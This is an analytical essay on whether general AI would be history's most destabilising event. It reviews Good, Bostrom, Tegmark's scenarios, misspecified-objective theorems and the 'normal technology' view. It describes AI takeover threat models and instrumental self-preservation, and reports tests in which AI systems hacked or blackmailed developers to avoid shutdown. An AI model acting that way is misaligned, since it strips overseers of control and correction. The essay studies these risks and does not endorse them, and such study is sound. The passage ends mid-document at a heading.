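# Whether general AI would be the most destabilising event in human history

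## What the claim says and how to measure it

General AI is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Some writers hold that its arrival would destabilise the world more than any earlier event, including the world wars and the industrial revolution. Their main reason is that general AI could have a wider range of outcomes, and more extreme ones, than any earlier technology. Some also argue that how one dominant group of organisms replaced another in the past is a poor guide to what AI would do, and some that advanced AI is better understood as the next stage of life on Earth than as a technology. Different writers make these claims, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

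A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An end state is a condition of the world that follows a great change and lasts for a very long time.

Researchers disagree about how to define general AI. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, requires, among other things, that the system be able to learn new intellectual tasks rapidly. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at a well-educated adult and divide human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities. On their scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Stronger systems have come out since. Others reject the human benchmark. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in skill, schooling and tools that "human-level" has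 no fixed reference point, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is general.

These disagreements matter a great deal for deciding whether a system qualifies as general AI, but less for this claim, which is about consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects, so a system could score below 100% and still upend the labour market.

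### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Irving John Good wrote several early versions of the claim. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over every problem in science and technology. He expected either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he wanted people to give them the aim of serving human beings.

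Three years later, Good was more guarded in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, and he guessed 1978 for the date. He also said that machine intelligence might reach a limit, although he thought this unlikely. People would then have machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work. An editor's note at the end of the essay added that some problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

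Later writers quote the version in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper often dated 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it, a condition that Burden (2023) quotes in full in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Good also saw danger in going without such a machine, and he opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

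Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Like his missed prediction for 1978, this counts against his sense of timing, not against the conditional argument. The argument's weak point is probably the one the 1962 editor noticed, that progress can depend on things other than intelligence. The idea kept a doubtful reputation for decades. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees placed its best-known advocates at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and likened belief in a coming singularity, the point at which technical progress becomes too fast to follow, to belief in the Rapture.

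The claim reached a general audience in 2014, when four scientists wrote about it in *The Independent*. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) called success in creating AI the biggest event in human history, and added that it might also be the last unless people learn to avoid the risks. They gave little argument for the ranking beyond observing that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what more intelligence would bring.

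Karnofsky (2016) provided a way to measure the claim in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A second definition listed kinds of AI that would probably qualify. One could do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Another could fill every necessary role of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Neither would need all human abilities.

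His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people who came across the definition imagined much too small a change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, so by definition it would change the world enormously. The open question is whether general AI would be transformative. Even if it were, meeting a threshold set at the scale of the industrial revolution would put it among the largest changes on record, but not necessarily above them. Hawking made both comparisons at the launch of a Cambridge research centre in 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said that AI could be the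 biggest event in the history of civilisation and also put it on a par with the industrial revolution.

### Biggest, most dangerous, most destabilising

Writers use "biggest" and "most destabilising" interchangeably, but the two claims differ, because the biggest event in history could go well from beginning to end. In the 2014 article, the sentence about the biggest event directly follows a list of hopes for an end to war, disease and poverty, and the danger is not mentioned until the next paragraph.

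"Most dangerous" is about the chance and severity of harm. A badly guarded store of smallpox is very dangerous, but it may change little if the harm never comes. "Most destabilising" is about how far, how fast and how unpredictably an event would change the world, and whether anyone could reverse the change. Great benefits can be destabilising in this sense. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes, that the more useful a technique could be, the more "unstabilizing" its effects can also be.

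In security studies, the word has a narrower sense, in which a weapon is destabilising if it rewards striking first. Suppose two rivals can each absorb an attack and still hit back, so neither gains by starting a war. Then one of them builds a missile shield that is too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop the weaker reply of a country already hit. In a crisis, both now have a reason to strike first, because the shield's owner might get away with it and its rival could lose the power to reply by waiting. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists forecasts of this type, including AI-built defences that undermine mutual deterrence and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. AI could be destabilising in this military sense well before general AI exists, and without changing daily life. The discussion below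 uses the broader sense.

### Four measures

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) comes closest to providing a ready-made scale. It reviews the literature on how technologies changed societies and sorts change by its breadth (how many parts of life it touches), its extremity (how large it is for its time) and whether it is practically irreversible. Breadth and extremity together make up this report's first measure, size. Moving to another country is a bigger change than taking a new route to work because it affects more parts of a person's life and changes them more.

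The second measure is speed, which determines how long people have to adjust. A rent increase of a third is a nuisance when a landlord spreads it over ten years and an emergency when it takes effect next month. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* relies heavily on this measure. The careers organisation expects AI to bring changes at least as profound as those that farming and industry brought, but thinks they might take decades or less, whereas the earlier changes took centuries or millennia.

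The third measure, the range of end states, is the most specific to the claim, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have no equivalent for it. Someone who renews the lease on a flat knows roughly what the next year will look like, while someone who sells everything to start a restaurant might end up rich, bankrupt or happily running a small café. The range has to be judged before the event, because afterwards there is only one outcome, which makes the past seem more orderly than it was for the people living through it.

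The last measure is difficulty of reversal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available after it has happened. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would very likely kill large numbers of people. The QWERTY keyboard more or less qualifies too, since typists have kept it for well over a century although many now think its layout is poor. The keyboard shows that an event can score high on one measure and almost nothing on another.

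No agreed formula combines the four measures. If general AI exceeded every earlier event on all of them, the claim would hold under any sensible weighting. If it led only on range, for example, the answer would depend on how much weight range should get, which reasonable people could disagree about.

### Diverse is not the same as polarised

The third measure combines two separate ideas. Outcomes are diverse when the possible end states differ greatly in kind, and polarised when probability is concentrated on very good and very bad end states.

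Possible futures could be scored from −100 (the worst) to +100 (the best). One hypothetical world has ten equally likely futures that differ in kind. For example, power shifts to cities in one and to religious bodies in another. But all ten are middling, scoring −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9. A second world has only two futures, one at −100 and one at +100, which are also equally likely. The average score is zero in both worlds.

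One measure of variety is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of future $i$. Entropy is about 3.3 bits in the ten-future world and 1 bit in the coin-toss world, so the ten-future world is far more varied. But the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average, is much larger in the coin-toss world, at 100 compared with about 5.7.

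A world can also have both properties. Five kinds of paradise and five kinds of ruin, all equally likely and close to the ends of the scale, would have an entropy of 3.3 bits and a standard deviation near 100. The claim that general AI brings more possible outcomes, and more extreme ones, describes roughly this distribution. Good's 1959 remark was only polarised, with two outcomes. His 1962 essay allowed for a middle outcome because it included a possible ceiling.

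A long list of imaginable futures, such as physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios, supports diversity but does not establish that the probability is concentrated at the extremes. Anyone can also lengthen the list by splitting one utopia into six, which raises the entropy without adding any knowledge about the world.

### Would it be an event?

The word "event" suggests a date, and general AI may not have one. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes two paths from general AI to superintelligence. On the first, often called a hard takeoff, machines improve themselves in rapid cycles and cause a sudden break in history. On the second, progress is slow and incremental, and the machines stay fairly stable. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote much of the early literature on superintelligence, thinks that reaching roughly human-level machines might take decades or centuries, but that the step from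 there to superintelligence is likely to be much quicker.

General AI may have no clear arrival date, because different abilities could reach the human level years apart. Hendrycks and colleagues reported very uneven scores, with GPT-5 getting full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. 80,000 Hours adds that rapid, destabilising changes could come in the run-up to general AI as well as after it.

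None of this refutes the claim, but it changes what AI should be compared with. Karnofsky calls the agricultural and industrial revolutions "epochal events", and neither happened on a particular day. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that no single technology, not even the steam engine, has clearly produced change on that scale alone; clusters of technologies did, together with other social factors. So the transition to general AI should be compared with earlier transitions from one fairly settled condition of the world to another, not with individual inventions. A gradual transition would score lower on speed. It might also score lower on difficulty of reversal, since people would have more chances to correct mistakes before they became entrenched, though slow changes can also become entrenched before anyone objects. It could still be as large as a sudden transition and have as wide a range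 of end states.

### Three positions

The disagreement has three main camps. Supporters of the wide-outcomes position hold that general AI could lead to more varied and more extreme end states than anything before it. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions adapt and stay in charge. A third group regards advanced AI as the next stage of life. If they are right, earlier technologies are the wrong comparison. Some in this group hold the succession view, that AI will, or should, take over from humanity as the leading form of life or mind.

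They disagree about how much power very capable systems would confer and how quickly, whether people would keep control, and what sort of thing AI is.

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion differently. Under their dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. Under their extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or be permanently disempowered. Their replacement doctrine is about AI replacing people at work, and is close to the normal-technology position. They don't include the next-stage-of-life position. The dominance and extinction doctrines are largely the same on how fast and how far AI will advance, but differ on whether humans will keep control of it.

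Both doctrines predict vast, fast and lasting change, but not all their adherents should be counted as supporters of the claim. Someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone expects only one end state. The wide-outcomes position requires real uncertainty about whether people can keep control, and about what they or the machines would do with it.

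## The case that general AI could end in more varied and more extreme ways

A plough or a nuclear reactor extends what people can do, but people decide how to use it. Those who expect a wider range of outcomes from general AI think it could make some of these decisions itself. If a very powerful system also sets the aims, the future depends on what those aims are, and possible aims differ enormously.

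An AI system could come to set aims of its own through ordinary delegation. If an owner tells it to make a shipping company profitable, it has to choose which ports to abandon, which officials to lobby and how much pollution to accept. Training could also give a system aims that nobody picked. Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing something that only resembles what they wanted.

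The contrast with earlier technology is slightly overstated, because television changed what people wanted, and large companies and states often pursue aims that few of their members would have chosen alone. But general AI could do the work of companies and states without the people who can now refuse orders, strike or talk to journalists.

General AI would widen the range of outcomes even if the machines obeyed perfectly. Amadori and colleagues describe the worry that whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority. A tyrant with obedient machines would not need the willing soldiers and tax collectors that past tyrants relied on. Someone using the machines to end malaria would also face fewer obstacles.

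A toy calculation shows how more power widens the range of outcomes. Let $a$ be the quality of an agent's aim, from −1 (terrible) to +1 (excellent), let $k$ be how much of the world the agent can reshape, from 0 to 100, and let the value of the outcome be $k \times a$. If $a$ is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5, an agent with $k = 10$ produces −5 or +5, and an agent with $k = 100$ produces −50 or +50. The standard deviation of the outcomes is $k$ times the standard deviation of $a$, so outcomes vary more as power grows, even if the aims are no better or worse. If people could be nearly sure of a good aim, more power would improve the outcome. The argument therefore depends on both great power and real doubt about the aim.

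### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it contradicts many people's first reply, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to do anything monstrous. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, on a graph where nearly every point is a possible agent. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

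The thesis defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, observes that people expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence because that is how they think of intelligent humans. The link looks weak even among humans. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* gives examples of highly intelligent people whose intelligence seems to have had little influence on their ethics.

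Some philosophers object that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would discover morality much as it would discover physics, and behave well. Bostrom's first reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

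Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system would do.

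These replies work for Bostrom's claim, which is about what is possible. He allows minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis shows that intelligence does not rule out terrible goals, but it does not show how likely they are.

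Varied goals need not produce varied outcomes either. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these help with almost any goal. The sand-counter and the paperclip-maker would both do better if nobody switched them off or changed their goals. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar argument that most goals a superintelligence might have would require a great deal of energy and computing equipment, so at some point it would take resources that people need to live.

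Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long warned about superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that one built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they argue that a superintelligence would pursue strange goals its makers never chose. They expect almost all of those goals to lead to human extinction, so their argument supports the claim that outcomes could be more extreme much better than the claim that they could be more varied.

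### How optimisation produces extremes

Even an ordinary goal can be dangerous. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he had worded it.

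Suppose a town has 100 units of labour and materials, and a system divides them between factory output and clean water, putting $x$ units into output and $100 - x$ into water. Its objective counts only output, so the objective equals $x$ and is largest at $x = 100$, which leaves nothing for water. This result requires no hostility to clean water, because each unit put into water reduces output by one unit and adds nothing to the objective.

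Including the water in the objective might not be enough. If water has a tenth of the weight of output, the total is $x + 0.1(100 - x) = 10 + 0.9x$, which is still largest at $x = 100$.

Suppose the townspeople's welfare is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100 - x}$, so they value both goods but value each additional unit of either one less. If the town starts with 20 units in output and 80 in water, its welfare is about 13.4. As the system shifts resources into output, welfare rises to a peak of about 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10 when the water is gone. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would conclude it was working well. If nobody can live without water, $x(100 - x)$ is a better measure of welfare, and it is zero at the system's optimum.

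Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved more general results of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a fixed objective that mentions only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature will be at its minimum. If an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned feature, and score higher, so its optimisation would not have settled.

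A minimum may be tolerable, as they acknowledge. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation is guaranteed to push the person's true welfare below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every welfare level $u$, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity.) Diminishing returns are a common reason for this condition to hold. Second, at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall far enough. The robot must also keep going until it gets as close as possible to the best available score, and nobody may change its objective along the way.

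Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about four features, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100 because attention is limited. A balanced service could score 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the objective is only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the optimum is about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, overall value rose at first, then levelled off and fell, ending below its starting point whichever two features the objective included.

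The result would not apply to a robot that left every unmentioned feature unchanged, because any gain on its objective would then be a real gain. Such a robot would be hard to build, since the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. People could also keep updating the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the objective always covers what people currently care about most, and the world changes slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also not interfere with the updates. They also show that, under some further mathematical assumptions, combining regular updates with a robot that leaves unmentioned features alone converges on the best possible state.

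The same mathematics allows for both extremes, because strongly optimising an incomplete goal ends badly if the goal stays fixed but can end very well if people keep correcting it. The theorem is weak evidence about today's systems, which developers often retrain and adjust. It is much more relevant to a superintelligence that acts too quickly for people to respond, or that resists changes to its goals for the reasons Bostrom gives.

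Adding a small reward for a mere means can have the same effect as leaving something out of an objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives $M/20$ for waiting in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent gets its best average reward by waiting there for ever. A person saving for a house can make a similar mistake by coming to enjoy the growing bank balance so much that they never buy one. The example shows that a small error can be enough, but it needs a large $M$ and a long wait, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

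Some systems, such as thermostats, keep a variable steady instead of maximising it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that Russell's claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring variables to plausible values but, as its title indicates, keeping something steady can also be a dangerous goal. A very capable system that had to hold a room at exactly 20 degrees for ever would have a reason to control anything that might change the temperature, including people who open windows.

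### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known list of possible end states comes from Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017) summarised its twelve scenarios in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads. In the table below, a cyborg is a person merged with machinery, and an upload is a human mind running on a computer.

| Scenario | Who holds power | What happens to humans |
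|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, under property rights | They survive |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, without private property | They survive with a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that enforces strict rules | They survive, and most approve |
| Protector god | An AI that intervenes in secret | They survive and feel in control |
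| Gatekeeper | An AI that interferes only to prevent another superintelligence | They survive, but technical progress stalls |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine a superintelligence | They survive, well or badly depending on those people |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI | Some survive, and they feel like zoo animals |
| Descendants | AIs that people regard as worthy heirs | They die out gracefully |
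| Conquerors | AIs that see people as a threat or a waste of resources | The AIs kill them |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | They survive |
| Reversion | A society that has given up modern technology, in the style of the Amish | They survive |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They wipe themselves out before building superintelligence |

The twelve scenarios on the list differ in whether humans survive and in whether they hold power. Humans die out in three. In several others they live on, some of them comfortably, without being in charge. Grouping the scenarios only by whether humanity survives would put the benevolent dictator, the zookeeper and the libertarian utopia together.

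People never build superintelligence in three of the twelve scenarios: 1984, reversion and self-destruction. The website Innovation Vista adds egalitarian utopia, on the grounds that nobody there has an incentive to build it. In six of the remaining eight, an AI holds the deciding power, although the gatekeeper AI uses very little of it. People hold that power in the enslaved god scenario, and everyone shares it in the libertarian utopia.

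Sorting the scenarios also involves judgement. Innovation Vista counts the zookeeper as a friendly AI that wants to live alongside people, even though it keeps them in a zoo. Later lists are longer. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 futures by how much control and well-being people have, and finds that most involve giving up control, though the count does not show how likely those futures are.

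Extinction may not be the worst possibility. Some writers worry about futures in which enormous numbers of people, or of digital minds able to feel pain, suffer for a very long time. Causing such suffering would not help an AI whose only goal was to count sand. Suffering on that scale would probably require an aim that involves minds. A cruel ruler with obedient machines could have such an aim, and so could an AI with a nearly correct goal, as in the town example, if that goal counted years of life but omitted everything that makes life worth living. A nearly correct goal could therefore do more harm than one unrelated to people.

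*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents on whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. Anyone could take part, and the institute promoted the survey alongside the book. People already interested in AI were therefore probably overrepresented, which the large number of responses doesn't correct.

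A national poll of Americans is better evidence of what the public wants. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The institute released the poll with a call to prohibit superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. Both surveys measure what people want, and people can want a future that is very unlikely.

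### Learned goals are not random draws

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write the goals by hand. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models can discuss kindness, boredom or revenge in ways that people recognise. Critics of the orthogonality argument conclude that the set of logically possible minds is a poor guide to the minds that people will build. They add that separately trained models often represent the world in similar ways, presumably because they learn from data about the same world. On this view, AIs that only want to count sand or make paperclips are very unlikely.

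Bostrom's paper lists inheritance as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motivations, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy because it learns from what people wrote, not from how their brains work, but its motivations would still be far from random.

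The usual reply is that a system can know about human values without having them. After a model has learned from human writing, developers train it further, often by rewarding success at tasks, and this can teach it habits that nobody intended. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by the AI company Anthropic and the research group Palisade Research in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves. Researchers had set up those situations, so the tests are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but they do show that training on human data does not reliably prevent it.

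Human goals also vary a great deal. The writing that models learn from includes nursing manuals and plans for conquest. A machine with recognisably human ambitions and far greater abilities could do wonderful or terrible things. Inheriting goals from human writing would therefore rule out the strangest goals but still leave a wide range.

The criticism seems right: nobody should treat all possible goals as equally likely. But it weakens a confident prediction of extinction more than it weakens the claim that outcomes could vary widely. Someone who first thought that almost any superintelligence would kill everyone, and then accepted that its goals would be partly human, would have to give more probability to good and mixed outcomes, and so would expect a wider range of futures than before.

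### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

The toy calculation assumed that a single aim steers events. But several companies and governments might have general AI at about the same time, and each would have reasons to stop the others from taking over. If one system began seizing power stations, other systems about as capable would resist it.

Rivalry between powerful systems could moderate the result in the town example, but it would protect only the things that at least one system's objective counts. Suppose a second, equally powerful system has an objective that counts only clean water. If the two agree on an even split, the town gets 50 units of each good, which is the best possible result for it, although neither system was aiming for that. But if the townspeople also need farmland and neither objective counts it, both systems would gain by using it up.

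The balance might not last. Under the dominance doctrine, a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research, until the leader has no serious rivals. That depends on how much AI would speed up the research and whether competitors could copy or steal the results.

People could also lose control through competition, without any AI system seizing it. Amadori and colleagues describe how organisations might delegate more and more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind less cautious competitors, especially in military settings. Each step could make sense for the organisation taking it, even if nobody wanted the overall result. A stable balance among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. European powers kept one another in check for much of the nineteenth century, and divided up most of Africa during the same period.

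The possibility of rival AIs is a stronger objection to the claim that outcomes would be more extreme than to the claim that they would be more varied. Compromises between rivals would make it harder for any one aim to reshape the whole world, but they could take many forms, depending on which systems were strongest and whom they served. A war between the rivals, or the loss of something none of them valued, could still be as bad as anything a single AI might do.

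## The case that AI is a normal technology

In the toy calculation above, outcomes became extreme only because $k$, how much of the world an agent can reshape, was large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and institutions to keep $k$ small, even if AI becomes far more capable.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species. They describe what they think is the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and also recommend that people treat AI as a normal technology. On the four measures, they accept that the change will be large, but they expect it to be gradual and people to stay in charge, which would make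 the worst end states less likely and leave more time to correct mistakes.

Amadori and colleagues define the replacement doctrine more broadly, to also include people who expect machines to do nearly all work, provided that an economy still exists and humans take part in it as owners and consumers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working, and more and more of their jobs to consist of controlling AI.

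### Why better AI might change things slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI model changes little until somebody builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Full adaptation might be extremely personalised software.

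Each stage of AI's development and adoption can move only so fast. A laboratory can release a new model within months, but a hospital that adopts it has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

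Improving one step of a process also does little if the delay is somewhere else. Suppose a company needs 20 days to agree a contract, with 2 days for drafting and 18 for the other side's lawyers, an insurer and a board meeting. An AI system that drafts instantly would save 10% of the time, and a system a thousand times better at drafting would save no more. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is usual, because earlier waves of technology have already sped up the easy parts of most work. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In law, faster work may just mean that each side produces more for the other to answer.

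The contract example also shows where the argument could fail. An AI system that could act for the other side, price the insurance and brief the board might shorten the remaining 18 days as well. People could still choose to read everything themselves and accept the delay, but a competitor might not.

### How factories took up electricity

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economic historian Paul David's study of it. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factory electrification took roughly forty years to reach 50%.

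Motors worked well long before that, but factory buildings didn't suit them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and about half the energy was lost to friction and vibration. According to the World Economic Forum's *Businesses weren't ready for electricity or digitalization* (2017), owners at first replaced the steam engine with one huge motor and changed nothing else, which gave them a quieter factory and cheaper fire insurance. The large gains came once manufacturers gave machines their own motors and laid out new factories around the flow of work. David linked the spread of these smaller motors to a five-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929.

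Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that it contributed little in Britain before 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy.

These cases make a lag likely, but they don't show how long it would last. The economist Paul Krugman accepts the comparison with electrification but wants to give other episodes equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s ended disappointingly early.

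AI also differs from a motor in ways that could shorten the wait. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people without anyone laying cables, and it can advise a factory owner on how to redesign the factory, which a motor could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first point. They say that instant access removes one bottleneck and probably speeds up adoption slightly, but that adoption feels dramatically faster because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. They don't consider AI advice on reorganisation, which seems to me the more serious difference.

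Most of the gains from electricity came from new factories, which took years and a great deal of money to build. If AI systems could help people set up new firms in weeks, the gains from AI could come before old firms changed.

### Ability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that brings power with it. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and see intelligence as only one source of it. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or legal authority achieves nothing unless people who have those things take the advice. Tools are another source of power. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 10,000 years ago but can do far more, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools that extend human ability.

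"AI as Normal Technology" argues that few real-world tasks are likely to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software. Others can test both predictions.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the rival forecast *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought biology set the limit. They think trained teams already get nearly all the useful information out of the available data, so extra computing power would add little. This is a reasonable guess about elections. But they also expect better AI to improve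 the human teams, and the more those teams rely on AI, the weaker a tie between them and AI alone would be as evidence for this view.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result doesn't settle the matter, because giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests.

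Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate case on safety, and point out that a reader can accept either case without the other. They think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Similarly, a bank cannot read a clerk's mind, so it caps the sums one clerk can transfer, asks for a second signature and keeps records. Narayanan and Kapoor say this sort of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis could be true but matter very little, because a system with terrible goals would lack the means to pursue them.

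An AI system may be much cleverer than the people who designed the checks on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this worry depends on never giving a system enough power for that to be disastrous, but competitors may be tempted to grant that much power anyway.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, rather than drastic restrictions. It argues that such restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that this argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

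None of this makes the future predictable. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Nobody could have worked out the social effects of cars or social media from the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage surprised most observers. Their position therefore allows for diverse outcomes, though it is much harder to reconcile with polarised ones.

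### What both sides accept

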